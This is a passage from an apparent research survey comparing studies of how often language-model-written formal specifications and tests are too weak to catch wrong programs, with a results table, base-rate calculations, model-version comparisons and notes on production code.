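The following table puts these results next to the main figures from earlier sections.

| Study | Fault | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues | no postcondition | 89% to 95% | files that Dafny accepted |
| Yan and colleagues | fails to verify, or is weaker than the reference (best model) | 92.3% | 300 harder programs |
| Silva and colleagues | allows more than one output | 70.2% | 359 contracts with the label "strong" |
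| Ye and colleagues | any error in the contract (best model) | 47.7% | 189 tasks |
| Mali and Karfa | vacuous hardware assertion | 27% | 905 assertions, including failed ones |
| Fan and colleagues | weaker than the English description | 12.5% | 909 outputs, including failed ones |
| Bursuc and colleagues | too weak | about 9% | a sample of about 120 successful outputs |
| Xie and colleagues | accepts a wrong output | 7.0% | 854 postconditions that experts had reviewed |
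| Wang and colleagues | lets a wrong program verify | 6.8% | 2,709 attempts, all on wrong programs |
| Breen and colleagues | does not match the task | 5.6% | 250 contracts left after a review |
| Agarwal and colleagues | accepts all it should, plus an invalid input or a wrong output | 3% to 19% | 581 tasks per model |
| Yang and colleagues | proved to accept a wrong output | 0% | 107 specifications that accept all right outputs |
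| Pasternak and colleagues | test also passes on stubs | 8% to 14% | tests that agents wrote |
| Charoosaei and colleagues | test passes only if the bug is present | 8% to 17% | tests that a model wrote for faulty code |

These rates are shares of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 70.2% includes contracts that allow harmless differences, such as the order of a list. The 92.3% includes failed proofs, which no user would mistake for success. The 7.0% and 5.6% are for contracts that people had already reviewed, unlike those behind the highest rate.

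Some rates also depend on which cases the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues gave their models only wrong programs to obtain the 6.8%, so it is not the chance that a verified program is wrong. To estimate that chance, we also need to know how often correct programs verify and how many of the user's programs are wrong to begin with. With GPT-5.5, 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of wrong ones verified. If half of a user's programs are wrong, the share of verified programs that are wrong is

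0.5 × 3.7 / (0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 25.2) = 12.8%

If only a fifth are wrong, the same calculation gives 3.5%.

Finding the row closest to the case at hand is more useful. For a contract that a model wrote from a description and nobody has reviewed, the closest rows are Agarwal and colleagues and Fan and colleagues. Both count contracts before any proof is attempted, and the share of easy contracts is likely to be higher among those that verify.

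### Whether newer models do better

Newer models usually score higher on the same test, but it is less clear whether they write fewer easy specifications. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the share of tasks with a specification that passed every stage rose from 4.3% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for GPT-5, and from 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 is newer than GPT-4o but scored only 1.2%.

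Much of this improvement came from better syntax. Among specifications that compiled, 7 of GPT-4o's 24 (29%) and 25 of GPT-5's 110 (23%) passed every stage. The few GPT-4o specifications that compiled were probably for easier tasks, so its higher rate does not mean it is better at specifying programs. The comparison does show that a higher overall score can come from fixing failures that a verifier would have reported anyway. The study found no easy specifications from any model, so it cannot show whether they are becoming rarer.

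Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of improvement. Among the wrong programs that passed verification, a weak specification was labeled as the cause in 6 cases for GPT-5.5 and 35 for GPT-5.4-mini. However, GPT-5.4-mini is smaller as well as older, so size may explain some of the difference.

Differences between developers can be at least as large. *Verus-SpecGym* found that 4.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts were too permissive but had no other fault, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, although both models appeared in early 2026. A rate measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another, even one released around the same time.

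### Production code

None of the studies in the table sampled contracts from production repositories. Agarwal et al. acknowledge that their contest problems each fit in a single file, and that specifications for larger systems may expose further weaknesses in the models. Most of the programs in the VeriFast study came from the tool's own examples and tutorials. Milanese et al. and Hora and Robbes examined tests in real projects but did not measure how many were too easy to pass.

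The rate in production could be higher than on contest problems, because ordinary requests often lack the precise input limits and required outputs that contest problems state, so a model has to guess more of the conditions. It could also be lower, because failed proofs in callers can expose some of the weak contracts in a large verified system.

To measure the rate, researchers could run a search like DafnyCert's on a random sample of verified methods from such repositories and ask the projects' developers whether the differences it finds matter.
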